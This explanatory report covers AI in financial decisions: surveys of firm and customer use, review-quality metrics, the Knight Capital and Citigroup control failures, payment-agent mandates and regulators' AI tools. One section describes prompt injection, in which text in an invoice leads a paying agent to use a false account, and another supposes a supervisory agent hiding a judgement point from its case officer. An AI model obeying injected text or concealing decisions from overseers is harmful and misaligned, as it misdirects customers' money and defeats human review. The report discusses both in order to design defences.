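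Sellers of monitoring software commonly say that at least nine in ten alerts are false alarms, and that AI can clear these so investigators can focus on the real ones. This is plausible, but the sellers have a commercial interest in saying it. A model that learns which alerts to close from analysts' past decisions will repeat any mistake the analysts made consistently. A bank can check for such mistakes by having people read a random sample of closed alerts, but if 0.5% of them were closed wrongly, reading 50 a day would find only about one missed case every four days.

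American banks generally have 30 days to file a report after detecting suspicious facts. In the EU, a regulation that mostly applies from July 2027 lets firms automate decisions based on their customer checks, but requires meaningful human intervention when they refuse a customer or end the relationship. The baker would benefit more from this rule than from human involvement in the report, because a report alone does not close the bakery's account.

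### What customers ask chatbots to do

Customers also share their financial decisions with AI, mostly by asking for information and advice. In *From Information to Delegation*, Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy Stripe Partners analysed the ChatGPT and Gemini conversations of 2,499 people in the United States and 3,805 in India. The conversations took place from August to October 2025 and included about 1.5 million messages from users. The researchers split long chats into single topics and trained software to find those about financial services and classify what the user wanted.

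Half of the American users and 44% of the Indian users had at least one such conversation in the three months. One conversation could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the user wanted the AI to do | Example | Share in the US | Share in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Explain compound interest | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape a decision | Recommend a mortgage | 58.6% | 49.7% |
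| Act | Cancel a subscription | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Nearly all the requests to act were instructions to track spending or keep a budget. The share of conversations in which users let the AI choose and carry out a transaction rounded to zero in both countries.

The "shape" category includes conversations in which the user may not have been choosing anything. In the US, its largest component (27.8% of conversations) was solving problems, such as a double charge or a suspected fraud. Comparing products or strategies accounted for 16.9%, and asking for the best one for 14.4%. The researchers had only the conversations, so they could not tell whether anyone followed the advice.

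The figure for "act" is also uncertain, because real examples were so scarce that the researchers had a language model write between 82% and 96% of the training examples for each type of request in this category. Their software may therefore have missed requests that real people worded differently. The low figure also partly reflects what the products could do in 2025, since a chatbot with no access to a user's bank account cannot move money.

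The participants volunteered and received payment for their data. They were younger than the general population, especially in India, where 89% were under 35. Three-quarters of the Indian participants were men. Older people with larger savings might delegate less, or ask more about investments and less about credit scores.

In Britain, more people say they would delegate decisions to AI. The FCA's *AI consumer research* is the source of Mills's finding that 20% of adults would use an AI that acted alone on their goals. Yonder drew the survey's sample from an online panel and set quotas to make it representative of people with an everyday bank account, who make up 98% of British adults. Respondents were only stating intentions, so 20% probably overstates how many would sign up today.

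Most of these users still formally make the final decision themselves. Someone who asks an AI which savings account is best and opens the first one it suggests has formally made the choice, just as a clerk who presses "confirm" on an AI's recommendation to refuse a loan has formally refused it. Bilal and colleagues argue that regulators should look at how far AI shapes decisions, as well as whether it carries them out.

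### What firms report in surveys

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), part of a series from the Bank of England and the FCA, found that 75% of the 118 firms that responded were using AI. According to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous, meaning that people were to step in for critical or ambiguous decisions.

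In October 2026, the two authorities published a successor, Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI. Of the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

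The 2% figure depends on the word "broad". In the same survey, 46% of firms had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for some actions. An agent that acts within set limits while people monitor it would be at level 5 of Mills's spectrum, the most autonomous. By that definition, the share of firms with highly autonomous agents could be closer to half, although many of these agents may only do minor tasks such as resetting passwords.

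Different definitions probably also explain why another survey got such a different result. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms surveyed. Unless autonomy is defined, the 2% and 58% figures could be used to support very different policies.

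The questions about agents also leave out older software. A bank whose scoring model has refused loans automatically for 15 years could truthfully answer that no agent approves outcomes for its customers.

International surveys cover more countries but mix very different respondents. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) and partners including the BIS and the World Bank, draws on 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators across 151 jurisdictions, an average of about four per jurisdiction. The vendors and regulators can report what they sell or observe, but they don't know how often a bank's staff override its models. The report describes an industry "in mid-transition" with a significant gap in execution.

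FT Longitude, a research business, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. Gibson (2026) reports in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* that 76% expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously and at scale by 2031. Only 18% said their bank had fully operational, embedded governance for AI models. EconoTimes (2026) adds in *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* that 10% said AI already made such risk and credit decisions at their bank.

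SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI tools to banks, sponsored the survey. The results suit both companies because they suggest that autonomous AI is coming and that banks need help governing it. A Microsoft executive said that the right guardrails, monitoring and human oversight would let banks "move faster". The sponsors' interest doesn't make the answers false, but it may have influenced which questions the executives were asked. For example, 92% said that at least one language model at their bank had been developed or was running outside formal governance. That figure counts a bank with one unapproved chatbot and 200 approved models the same as a bank with no controls.

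| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | 118 UK firms | How automated is each use of AI? | 55% of uses had some automated decision-making |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | 105 UK firms in full | What may your agents do? | 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents |
| CCAF, 2026 | 628 firms, vendors and regulators worldwide | How is the industry adopting AI? | An industry in transition |
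| FCA, 2026 | 5,026 UK bank customers | Would you use this service? | 20% would let AI act alone |
| FT Longitude for SAS and Microsoft, 2026 | 300 banking executives worldwide | What do you expect by 2031? | 76% expected autonomous decisions at scale |

The 76% and the 9% are compatible because executives were predicting five years ahead in one survey, while British firms were reporting current use and plans for the next year in the other. The figures for the present are much closer, at 10% of executives and at most 9% of firms. The forecast may prove right, and Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, reports a similar expectation that autonomous agents will become mainstream within five years. But people who buy or sell AI have reasons to expect it to succeed.

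Some of the largest firms are still cautious about letting AI trade. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself.

### Why stated oversight may overstate control

Surveys like the Bank of England's count firms or AI systems, so they don't show what share of customers' decisions AI makes alone. Suppose 100 lenders answer a survey and two say that their AI decides alone. If those two are large online lenders that handle 40% of all applications, AI alone decides 40% of applications even though only 2% of lenders report using it that way. Similarly, a bank may have people review nine of its ten AI systems but use the tenth for most of its customers.

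The person who fills in the questionnaire may also describe the policy rather than what staff do, since the policy is what head office knows. In 2017 someone at Earnest could have answered from the written rules that a senior officer approved every exception, but the allegations suggest that this answer would have been wrong.

There are signs of the same problem in the British results. According to DIGIT, 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. A reviewer at such a firm may have the authority to override a system but know too little about it to judge when to do so.

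According to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026), industry participants told the Bank of England in February 2026 that traditional methods of control were under strain as generative AI and agents moved into core processes. The FCA found weak oversight through its own supervision of firms, which is better evidence than a questionnaire because supervisors can ask to see the files.

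### The figures that would show who decides

If two banks both say that a person reviews every refusal their AI recommends, regulators could learn more by asking how often reviewers override the AI, how long reviews take and how often refusals are reversed on appeal.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals recommended by the AI | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overridden by the first reviewer | 50 (0.5%) | 400 (4%) |
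| Median review time | 20 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Refusals contested by customers | 500 | 500 |
| Reversed on appeal | 150 (30%) | 40 (8%) |
| Reversed without new information | 100 | 10 |

Bank A's low override rate probably reflects weak review rather than an excellent AI. Its reviewers spend 20 seconds on each refusal. When customers complained, a second person reversed 100 decisions using the same information the first reviewer had, twice as many as the first reviewers corrected among all 10,000 refusals. The other 50 reversals are weaker evidence of poor review, because those customers supplied facts that were not in the file.

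Bank B's reviewers seem to be exercising judgement, but the table does not show whether their judgement is good. Some of the 400 overrides may have been loans to people who could not afford them. To find out, the bank would have to track those borrowers' defaults and compare them with the model's predictions, as in the earlier calculation.

Each figure can mislead if a regulator looks at it alone. A reviewer who leaves a file open during lunch inflates the average review time, so the share of files confirmed faster than anyone could read them is more informative. A low reversal rate may mean that appeals staff also defer to the AI. A regulator could check for this by comparing the rate with complaints decided by an outside body such as the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service. If Bank B had received only five complaints instead of 500, the most likely explanation would be that customers did not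 know they could complain.

Most banks could produce these numbers cheaply, because their case-management software already records who opened a file, when, and what they decided. Setting a target would be a mistake, though. If a regulator required reviewers to override 3% of refusals, banks would meet the quota, and some borrowers would get loans they could not repay. A regulator could instead compare banks with similar customers and examine the files of those whose figures stand out.

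## Security controls on AI that can trade or pay, and incidents that tested them

Requiring an underwriter to approve every loan payment keeps the final decision in human hands only if the bank's systems stop the AI agent that prepares the payments from sending them without approval. Trading firms faced the problem of software acting without permission long before banks had AI agents, and regulators have described two of the firms' worst failures in detail.

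### Controls on an agent that pays out loans

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to pay out loans that its underwriters have approved. The bank first gives the agent its own identity, so that staff can tell the agent's actions from those of employees. If the agent used an underwriter's login, the records would attribute its payments to the underwriter.

The bank then limits the agent's permissions. The agent needs to read approved loans and create payments, but not to approve loans or change the account a borrower has chosen. Having the payment system reject such requests is safer than instructing the agent not to make them, because a language model may not follow every instruction.

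A mandate is a recorded permission that says what an agent may do, within what limits and until when. For example, a mandate might cover small-business loans until the end of the year, with a limit of £50,000 per payment and £2 million per day. The daily limit matters because software can make thousands of small payments before anyone notices. In trading, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to block unusually large orders and cap the number of messages their algorithms send. After a set number of repeated trades, their systems must also disable the strategy until a designated employee turns it back on.

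The bank can require a second person to approve payments above the limit. That person should see the amount and recipient from the bank's own records, because the agent's summary may contain the error they need to catch. Under the EU regulation, a trading firm may send an order its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

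Logs let staff reconstruct what happened. They should show which mandate the agent relied on, as well as the inputs and outputs that any decision record needs. The bank should store them where the agent cannot alter them.

A kill switch stops the system's activity at once but cannot undo trades or payments that have already gone through. The EU regulation requires trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, so they must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2017), considers this ability essential when an algorithm goes wrong, but does not require a single button that covers every system.

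Finally, the bank needs a way to continue its work by hand after it stops the agent. The EU regulation requires trading firms to plan for the loss of systems, staff or suppliers, train employees in the plan and test it every year.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

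Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. That function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function.

In July 2012 Knight's technicians installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran the program. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran the old function, which no longer had a counter to stop it. That server made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

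Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened, when its systems sent staff 97 automated e-mails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

Once trading began, senior staff at Knight saw large positions build up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the account to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, so anyone watching had to remember it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, more than 3,000 times the limit.

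Staff then tried to find the fault while the program was still trading, and made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers began running the old function too. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Forty-five minutes was long enough for Knight's staff to notice that something was wrong. But they needed to know what to turn off, and that they were allowed to do so before they understood the fault. A control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones could have acted before anyone knew the cause.

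### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account of the order.

The trader did check the order. A field on the screen normally showed the order's total value, but the price feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of minus one. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, which was the figure the trader expected.

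At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode the rest, which were soft blocks, all together and without reading the whole list. One of them should have shown the total value of the basket, but because of the missing prices it showed only that the value could not be found. A final box then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

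| Stage | Value of the order |
|---|---|
| What the trader intended | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Left after the algorithm's own controls suspended most orders | About $25 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Much of the difference between the last two figures is due to the algorithm's pace. The trader had chosen one that spreads sales over the day, so most of the shares were unsold when the trader spotted an odd figure on a risk screen at 09:07. The order was cancelled at 09:10, after several attempts. Several European share indices had fallen sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

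The team that monitored such orders was on leave and had handed over to a desk that normally watched clients' trades. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. While the market fell, its staff phoned colleagues and read news services to find out why. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

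Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a hard block on the total value of a basket in 2013, but its London desk had no such block. The FCA found that one would have stopped the whole order, and Citigroup added it within two weeks. The FCA and PRA fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The PRA considered the failures especially serious because it had repeatedly told the firm that its trading controls were poor.

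### Hard blocks, warnings and time to react

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake | A technician missed one server | A trader used the wrong field |
| Warnings | 97 e-mails that nobody acted on | 711 warnings in one box |
| Missing hard block | A limit on the whole firm's exposure | A limit on the basket's total value |
| Time before the orders stopped | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |
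| Loss | More than $460 million | $48 million |

Neither firm was using the kind of AI agent that banks are now adopting. But a hard block works the same way whether an order comes from a trader, an old program or a language model, because it checks the order, not the reasoning behind it.

Warnings are weaker because they depend on someone reading them. At three seconds each, Citigroup's 711 warnings would have taken about 36 minutes to read. Traders who regularly dismiss warnings about sound orders also come to expect the next warning to be harmless, much as automation bias leads reviewers to stop checking a reliable AI. A single message showing the order's total value, with a prompt to retype it, might have worked better.

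Hard blocks can also miss large errors. The one Citigroup added in London stops any basket worth more than $4 billion, about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. An order ten times too large, worth $580 million, would probably have passed the new hard blocks, and the firm would again have depended on warnings to catch it. A lower limit would catch more mistakes but would also stop some genuine large orders. The firm would then need a quick way to approve those orders, because traders will press for a higher limit if approval is slow.

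Both firms were already subject to rules on trading controls. The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that seem to be mistakes or duplicates. Brokers must keep the financial controls under their direct and exclusive control, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls did comply, and nobody noticed the difference. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, about 3% of the firm's trading loss.

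The EU regulation also requires an independent risk team to monitor trading alongside the trader, with alerts within five seconds of an event. The alerts about Citigroup's large orders appeared that quickly, but the people who received them did nothing useful for 14 minutes. Faster alerts would not have helped, so a regulator can learn more by asking who receives an alert, whether that person can stop the trading and when they last practised doing so.

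These notices show how controls fail, but not how often. Regulators publish them after large failures that end in a penalty, not when a hard block stops a mistyped order. To estimate how reliable the controls are, a regulator would have to collect figures from many firms on blocked orders, overridden warnings and mistakes that staff caught in time.

### What agents need before they can pay

In trading, the firm that runs the software usually also sends the orders. But when a customer's AI agent makes a payment, the agent may belong to a technology company, and the customer's money may be in an account at a bank that has never dealt with that company. Mills lists six requirements for agents to act safely across firms.

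| Building block | What it has to settle | What is missing in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What the customer wants, what the agent can see and what it has done | Customers' records are spread across firms in different formats |
| Identity | Which agent is acting, and for whom | Nobody keeps a register of the companies that run agents |
| Delegation | What the agent may do | Customers have no standard way to authorise an agent across different services |
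| Execution | How the money moves | Payment rules assume that a person approves |
| Liability | Who bears the loss if the agent causes harm | Firms cannot be sure when they would have to pay |
| Audit | What the agent did and on whose authority | Regulators may see only what platforms choose to disclose |

Payment rules were written for cases where the customer starts a payment, the bank checks who they are and the money moves. An AI agent may act weeks after the customer gave it permission. Mills explains that the bank then has to establish whether the customer consented, and whether that permission is still valid and covers the payment.

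Mills thinks a bank that cannot tell who would be liable for a loss will probably ask the customer to confirm every payment. He regards these extra steps as an obstacle to more autonomous services, but they also ensure that a person approves each payment. Customers who have to confirm twenty payments a week may stop reading the details, though, so fewer requests could give them more control. A bank might ask only about new recipients and unusually large amounts.

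Agents already make payments on a large scale in some countries. According to Mills, the Chinese payment service Alipay processed 120 million transactions started by agents in one week in February 2026. Bilal and colleagues found that the American and Indian chatbot users they studied almost never asked an AI to carry out a transaction, partly because of the products' limits at the time. Mastercard and Visa are testing payments by agents, and Stripe and OpenAI have developed a protocol that lets agents buy from businesses.

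These private standards are not all compatible, and customers may have to cancel an agent's permission differently on each platform. Mills recommends developing common standards through Open Finance, a project to let customers share their financial data between firms, but concedes that agents may spread faster than the project advances.

PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported in October that the FCA planned a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reported that the main concern behind the FCA's November expectations was agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Some of these products may need authorisation, either at launch or once their makers add features.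 O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported that the FCA also wanted agents to have clear limits.

### A mandate for the bakery

Suppose the baker wants an agent to pay the bakery's suppliers. In the bank's app, the baker names the agent and lists five suppliers with their account numbers. The agent may spend up to £600 per payment and £2,000 per month without the baker's approval. The baker must approve anything above either limit, and the mandate expires on 31 March unless the baker withdraws it sooner. The bank checks every request against these terms.

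| The agent's requests during March | What the bank does | Total spent without asking |
|---|---|---|
| £480 to the flour mill | Pays | £480 |
| £750 to the dairy | Asks the baker, because the payment is over £600 | £480 |
| £590 to the flour mill, at a new account number | Refuses | £480 |
| Two payments of £590 to the egg farm | Pays both | £1,660 |
| £400 to the flour mill | Asks the baker, because the total would reach £2,060 | £1,660 |
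| £90 to the dairy, five minutes after the baker withdraws the mandate | Refuses | £1,660 |

The bank can check these terms because each one concerns an amount, an account or a date. It could not easily enforce a mandate to "buy ingredients at a sensible price" because it doesn't know what the bakery needs. The limits cap the baker's loss but don't improve the agent's choices, so the agent could still spend £1,900 on flour that will go off before anyone can use it.

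Without the monthly limit, a faulty agent could make 100 payments at the £600 limit in a few minutes and spend £60,000. The list of account numbers protects against theft, because a criminal who took over the agent could pay only the bakery's usual suppliers.

The baker must be able to cancel the mandate directly with the bank. If the baker could cancel only through the company that runs the agent, and that company's systems were down or under a criminal's control, the bank would keep paying. Even immediate cancellation will not recover money that has already left the account.

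A clear mandate would also help settle disputes. UK banks must generally refund payments that the customer did not authorise. If the bank let through a payment to an account not on the list, the baker would have a strong claim. But if the agent paid the egg farm twice for the same eggs, the bank could say that the baker had authorised both payments by setting up the mandate. The baker would then have to recover the money from the farm or the company that runs the agent, and Mills's point about unsettled liability would apply.

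### How criminals could misdirect an agent

A criminal could attack an AI agent that pays invoices by putting text in an invoice, e-mail or web page that the agent treats as an instruction from its user. This attack, called prompt injection, is possible because language models receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, and do not always keep the two apart. Developers can train models to resist it, but a bank should assume that some attempts will succeed.

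The bakery's mandate would limit the damage because the bank enforces it separately from the agent. If malicious text caused the agent to use a false account number for the flour mill, the bank would still refuse the payment. A firm can also divide the work so that the AI that reads outside documents cannot make payments. That AI can only pass a few fields, such as an amount and an invoice number, to a separate program that checks them against an order.

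A criminal who steals the digital key that identifies an AI agent can send requests that look genuine. Training the model does not help, because the model is not involved. Banks can reduce the risk by issuing keys that expire quickly, work only from approved systems and carry few permissions. They should also watch for changes in behaviour, such as an agent that normally pays suppliers on weekday mornings starting to pay them at 3 a.m.

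Human approval helps against both kinds of attack only if the approver has reliable information. If the agent has accepted a false account number, it will probably ask the baker to approve the payment as a routine bill from the mill. The bank should therefore warn the baker, in its own message, that the bakery has never paid this account.

### Cyber attacks after Mythos Preview

The AI models released in 2026 made regulators more worried about attacks on the systems behind these controls. Mills points to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in real software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, confirmed that Mythos Preview could exploit weakly protected systems but could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mills assumes such abilities will be widely available by 2030.

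A criminal who can change a bank's payment software could raise a limit, add a recipient or turn off a log without deceiving the bank's AI agent or the person who approves payments. Mills expects firms that have neglected basic security to become increasingly exposed, and all firms to face pressure to repair flaws faster. The AI models that help attackers find flaws can also help defenders find them first, but a bank still has to test and install each repair, and a rushed change can itself cause a failure, as Knight's did.

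Mills says firms will have to decide which security decisions software can make alone, which need a person's approval and which need a person's active judgement. One sensible division is to let software stop an agent without asking but require a person to restart it. The EU's trading regulation already works this way for strategies that repeat too often. Wrongly stopping a payment usually costs less than wrongly sending one, because the bank can send a stopped payment later. But wages may then arrive late, and a fund that cannot sell during a market fall may lose more than a faulty order would have cost it.

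### When the supplier fails

A bank may run its payment agent on a model from one company and computers from another. If either fails, the bank and others that use the same supplier lose their agents at the same time. Mills warns that regulators may not see how many firms depend on one supplier until something goes wrong.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and other financial firms remain fully responsible for meeting their obligations when they buy technology from suppliers. They must keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers, secure certain rights in those contracts and, for important functions, plan how they would leave the supplier. They must also report major technology incidents to their regulators. These reports could eventually show how often serious failures happen, but not how many the controls prevented.

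European authorities can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, inspect it and make recommendations. If the supplier does not deal with the risks, national regulators can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend their use of its service. This threat is credible only if the banks can manage without the service. In the UK, the Treasury can designate critical suppliers, which the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England oversee.

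The EU's trading regulation similarly requires investment firms to know enough about the software they buy to meet their obligations. That is harder with a general-purpose AI model. A supplier can update the model without changing how the bank connects to it, and an agent that used to ask for approval at the right moments may then behave differently. The bank should test the agent again after every update, but any hard limits it runs on its own systems will still apply in the meantime.

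A plan to leave a supplier is of little use on the day the supplier fails. If a bank's AI agent sends 3,000 loan payments a day and an employee can check and send 60, the bank would need 50 trained people to replace it. With only ten, it could send 600 a day and would have to decide in advance which borrowers cannot wait, such as someone completing a house purchase that afternoon. A yearly test would show whether the ten can still do the work.

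The fallback also affects whether anyone will use the kill switch. A manager who suspects that the agent is paying the wrong accounts, but knows that stopping it will halt every loan payment, may wait for proof while more money leaves. If ten people are ready to take over the urgent cases, the manager can stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

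## How regulators use AI in their own decisions

Financial regulators use AI to translate, search and summarise what firms send them, and to pick out the files and trades that most need attention. At the authorities that have publicly described their tools, officials still make the decisions. A regulator has legal duties that a private bank lacks, because it exercises public power over firms and people who cannot choose a different regulator.

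### The European Central Bank's tools

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area together with national authorities. Most of its supervisory decisions are about whether a bank's candidate for a post, often a board seat, is "fit and proper". The bank sends in a questionnaire about the candidate, and a tool called Heimdall translates the answers into English and flags possible problems. Specialists at the ECB and the national authority then assess the candidate.

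In *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision*, an article in the ECB's own newsletter, Hoppe (2025) credits Heimdall with helping to cut processing time from 109 days in 2023 to 97 days in 2024. Supervisors began using the tool widely in late 2023, so the timing fits, but the ECB did not compare these cases with similar ones handled without it. The figures measure only speed, not whether supervisors rejected the right candidates. Automation bias could also lead specialists to overlook problems that Heimdall did not flag.

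Hoppe describes several other tools.

| Tool | What it does | What supervisors do |
|---|---|---|
| Athena | Translates and summarises documents, and answers questions about them with references to the sources | Choose the documents and questions, and judge the answers |
| OSICredit | Helps select loan files for inspection, partly by machine learning | Review the files one by one |
| Navi | Maps who owns a bank and which firms have links to it | Decide whether a merger or a new owner is acceptable |
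| Delphi | Gathers market indicators and news about banks | Decide whether to contact the bank or act |

The ECB (2026) reports that it has since upgraded Athena with large language models and given supervisors AI assistants for querying data and reviewing documents. The consultancy iason lists another tool, Medusa, for managing supervisory findings. The ECB also runs more than a hundred simpler software robots. One helps calculate how much extra capital a bank should hold, but a team of supervisors sets the final figure.

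OSICredit shows how software can affect a decision that people make. A bank may have millions of mortgages, and inspectors can read only a few hundred files. The inspectors make the findings themselves, but they may never see a certain kind of bad loan if the software does not recognise it. Adding a random sample would help. If 3% of the bank's loans have a fault that the software cannot detect, 100 extra files chosen at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of opening at least one of the faulty loans.

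### Tools in London and Singapore

The FCA is building a tool to speed up applications from firms that need its permission to do business. Its 2026/27 work programme also includes using generative AI to review firms' documents, starting in authorisations and supervision. The FCA called its tests of the document reviews successful but gave no error rates in its announcement. It said its people would remain "at the heart of decision-making".

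In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive said the regulator was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" for suspected market abuse (Rathi, 2026). The FCA receives a billion rows of market data a day, far more than people can read. If an agent flagged one row in a million, it would produce 1,000 alerts a day. If staff could investigate only 50 of them, the agent's ranking would determine which 950 nobody looked at. Staff would still decide whom to pursue, but only among the cases that reached them.

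Singapore's MAS described a similar tool, Apollo, in 2019. It calculates measures that experts use to examine suspicious trading, then predicts how likely an expert is to conclude that someone manipulated the market. The prediction helps investigators choose cases, but the tool will probably miss whatever the experts miss. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that by December 2026 regulators were also using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

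Regulators need skilled staff to check these tools, but the Cambridge SupTech Lab, a university group that helps authorities adopt such technology, found that 55% of financial authorities had too few people with data skills. That figure is a few years old, but the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics expects the gap between firms' and supervisors' use of AI to widen. Supervisors warned in November that their AI tools must be properly embedded in their work (Central Banking, *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say*, 2026).

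### The agentic supervisory model

Mills recommends that the FCA develop an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents would do much of the work of processing applications, monitoring firms and preparing action against them. The FCA would go no further than the approver level on his autonomy spectrum, and people would decide on intervention and enforcement.

Mills argues, in part, that some problems are visible only across firms. Suppose twelve lenders buy the same credit model, and after an update each refuses slightly more older applicants. No lender sees a change large enough to investigate. An FCA tool that compared outcomes across all twelve could detect the pattern within days, and an official could then decide whether to question the lenders or the supplier. The tool would require firms to send the FCA more data, more often and in a standard format, which would be harder for small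 firms. Mills also warns that closer monitoring could discourage reasonable risk-taking unless the FCA thinks carefully about how large a problem must be before it acts.

The limit at the approver level still leaves room for automation. Mills also wants the FCA to automate "routine, lower-risk processes", and he would not require supervisors to handle communication between the FCA's agents and firms' agents. Nobody is likely to object if an FCA agent asks a firm's agent for a missing page, but a request for two years of customer complaints could take the firm a week and might make it worry that it is under investigation. The FCA would have to decide which questions its agents may send without approval.

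In October the FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes faster, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. Later that month, Rathi's draft speech for a City of London dinner described agents that would review cases and point out gaps in the evidence. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* reports that the draft included no timetable and left judgements about AI-driven market manipulation to human specialists.

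### One licence application at the permitted levels

Suppose a start-up asks the FCA for permission to lend to consumers. The FCA has to judge whether the firm has enough money, suitable managers and a workable business plan. Mills lists the kinds of task agents could do at each level, and the table applies them to this example.

| Level | What the AI does | What the case officer does |
|---|---|---|
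| 1. Operator | Summarises the business plan and lists missing documents | Assesses the application and decides |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts questions about the forecasts and revises them with the officer | Edits the questions, assesses the answers and decides |
| 3. Consultant | Finds that the finance director used to work for a lender that collapsed, and proposes an enquiry | Decides whether to pursue it and whether to grant permission |
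| 4. Approver | Prepares an approval, or a notice proposing refusal, with reasons | Authorises the document, changes it or sends it back |

At level 5, which Mills rules out, the AI would grant the permission itself and officials would monitor the results.

At level 3, Mills expects agents to run the process and consult people "at judgement points". If the agent decides what counts as a judgement point, it could treat the finance director's history as a routine check and mark it complete, and the officer may never learn that there was anything to judge. The FCA could reduce this risk by listing the questions an officer must always answer, such as whether each director is suitable.

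At level 4, the officer receives a finished document that is probably much shorter than the application. Checking it properly means going back to the evidence, which uses some of the time the agent saved. Mistakes in the start-up's favour are also harder to discover. A start-up that is wrongly refused permission has a strong reason to appeal, but the future customers harmed by a wrong approval do not know that the application exists. The FCA should therefore check a sample of its approvals at least as carefully as its refusals.

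### Legal reasons for a human decision

A legislature gives a regulator powers for particular purposes, and courts can check whether the regulator used them properly. That check usually requires the regulator to give reasons. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU institutions, including the ECB, to give reasons for their decisions and to hear people before taking a measure against them. When the FCA proposes to refuse an application, it must send a warning notice with its reasons, let the applicant respond, and give reasons again if it then refuses.

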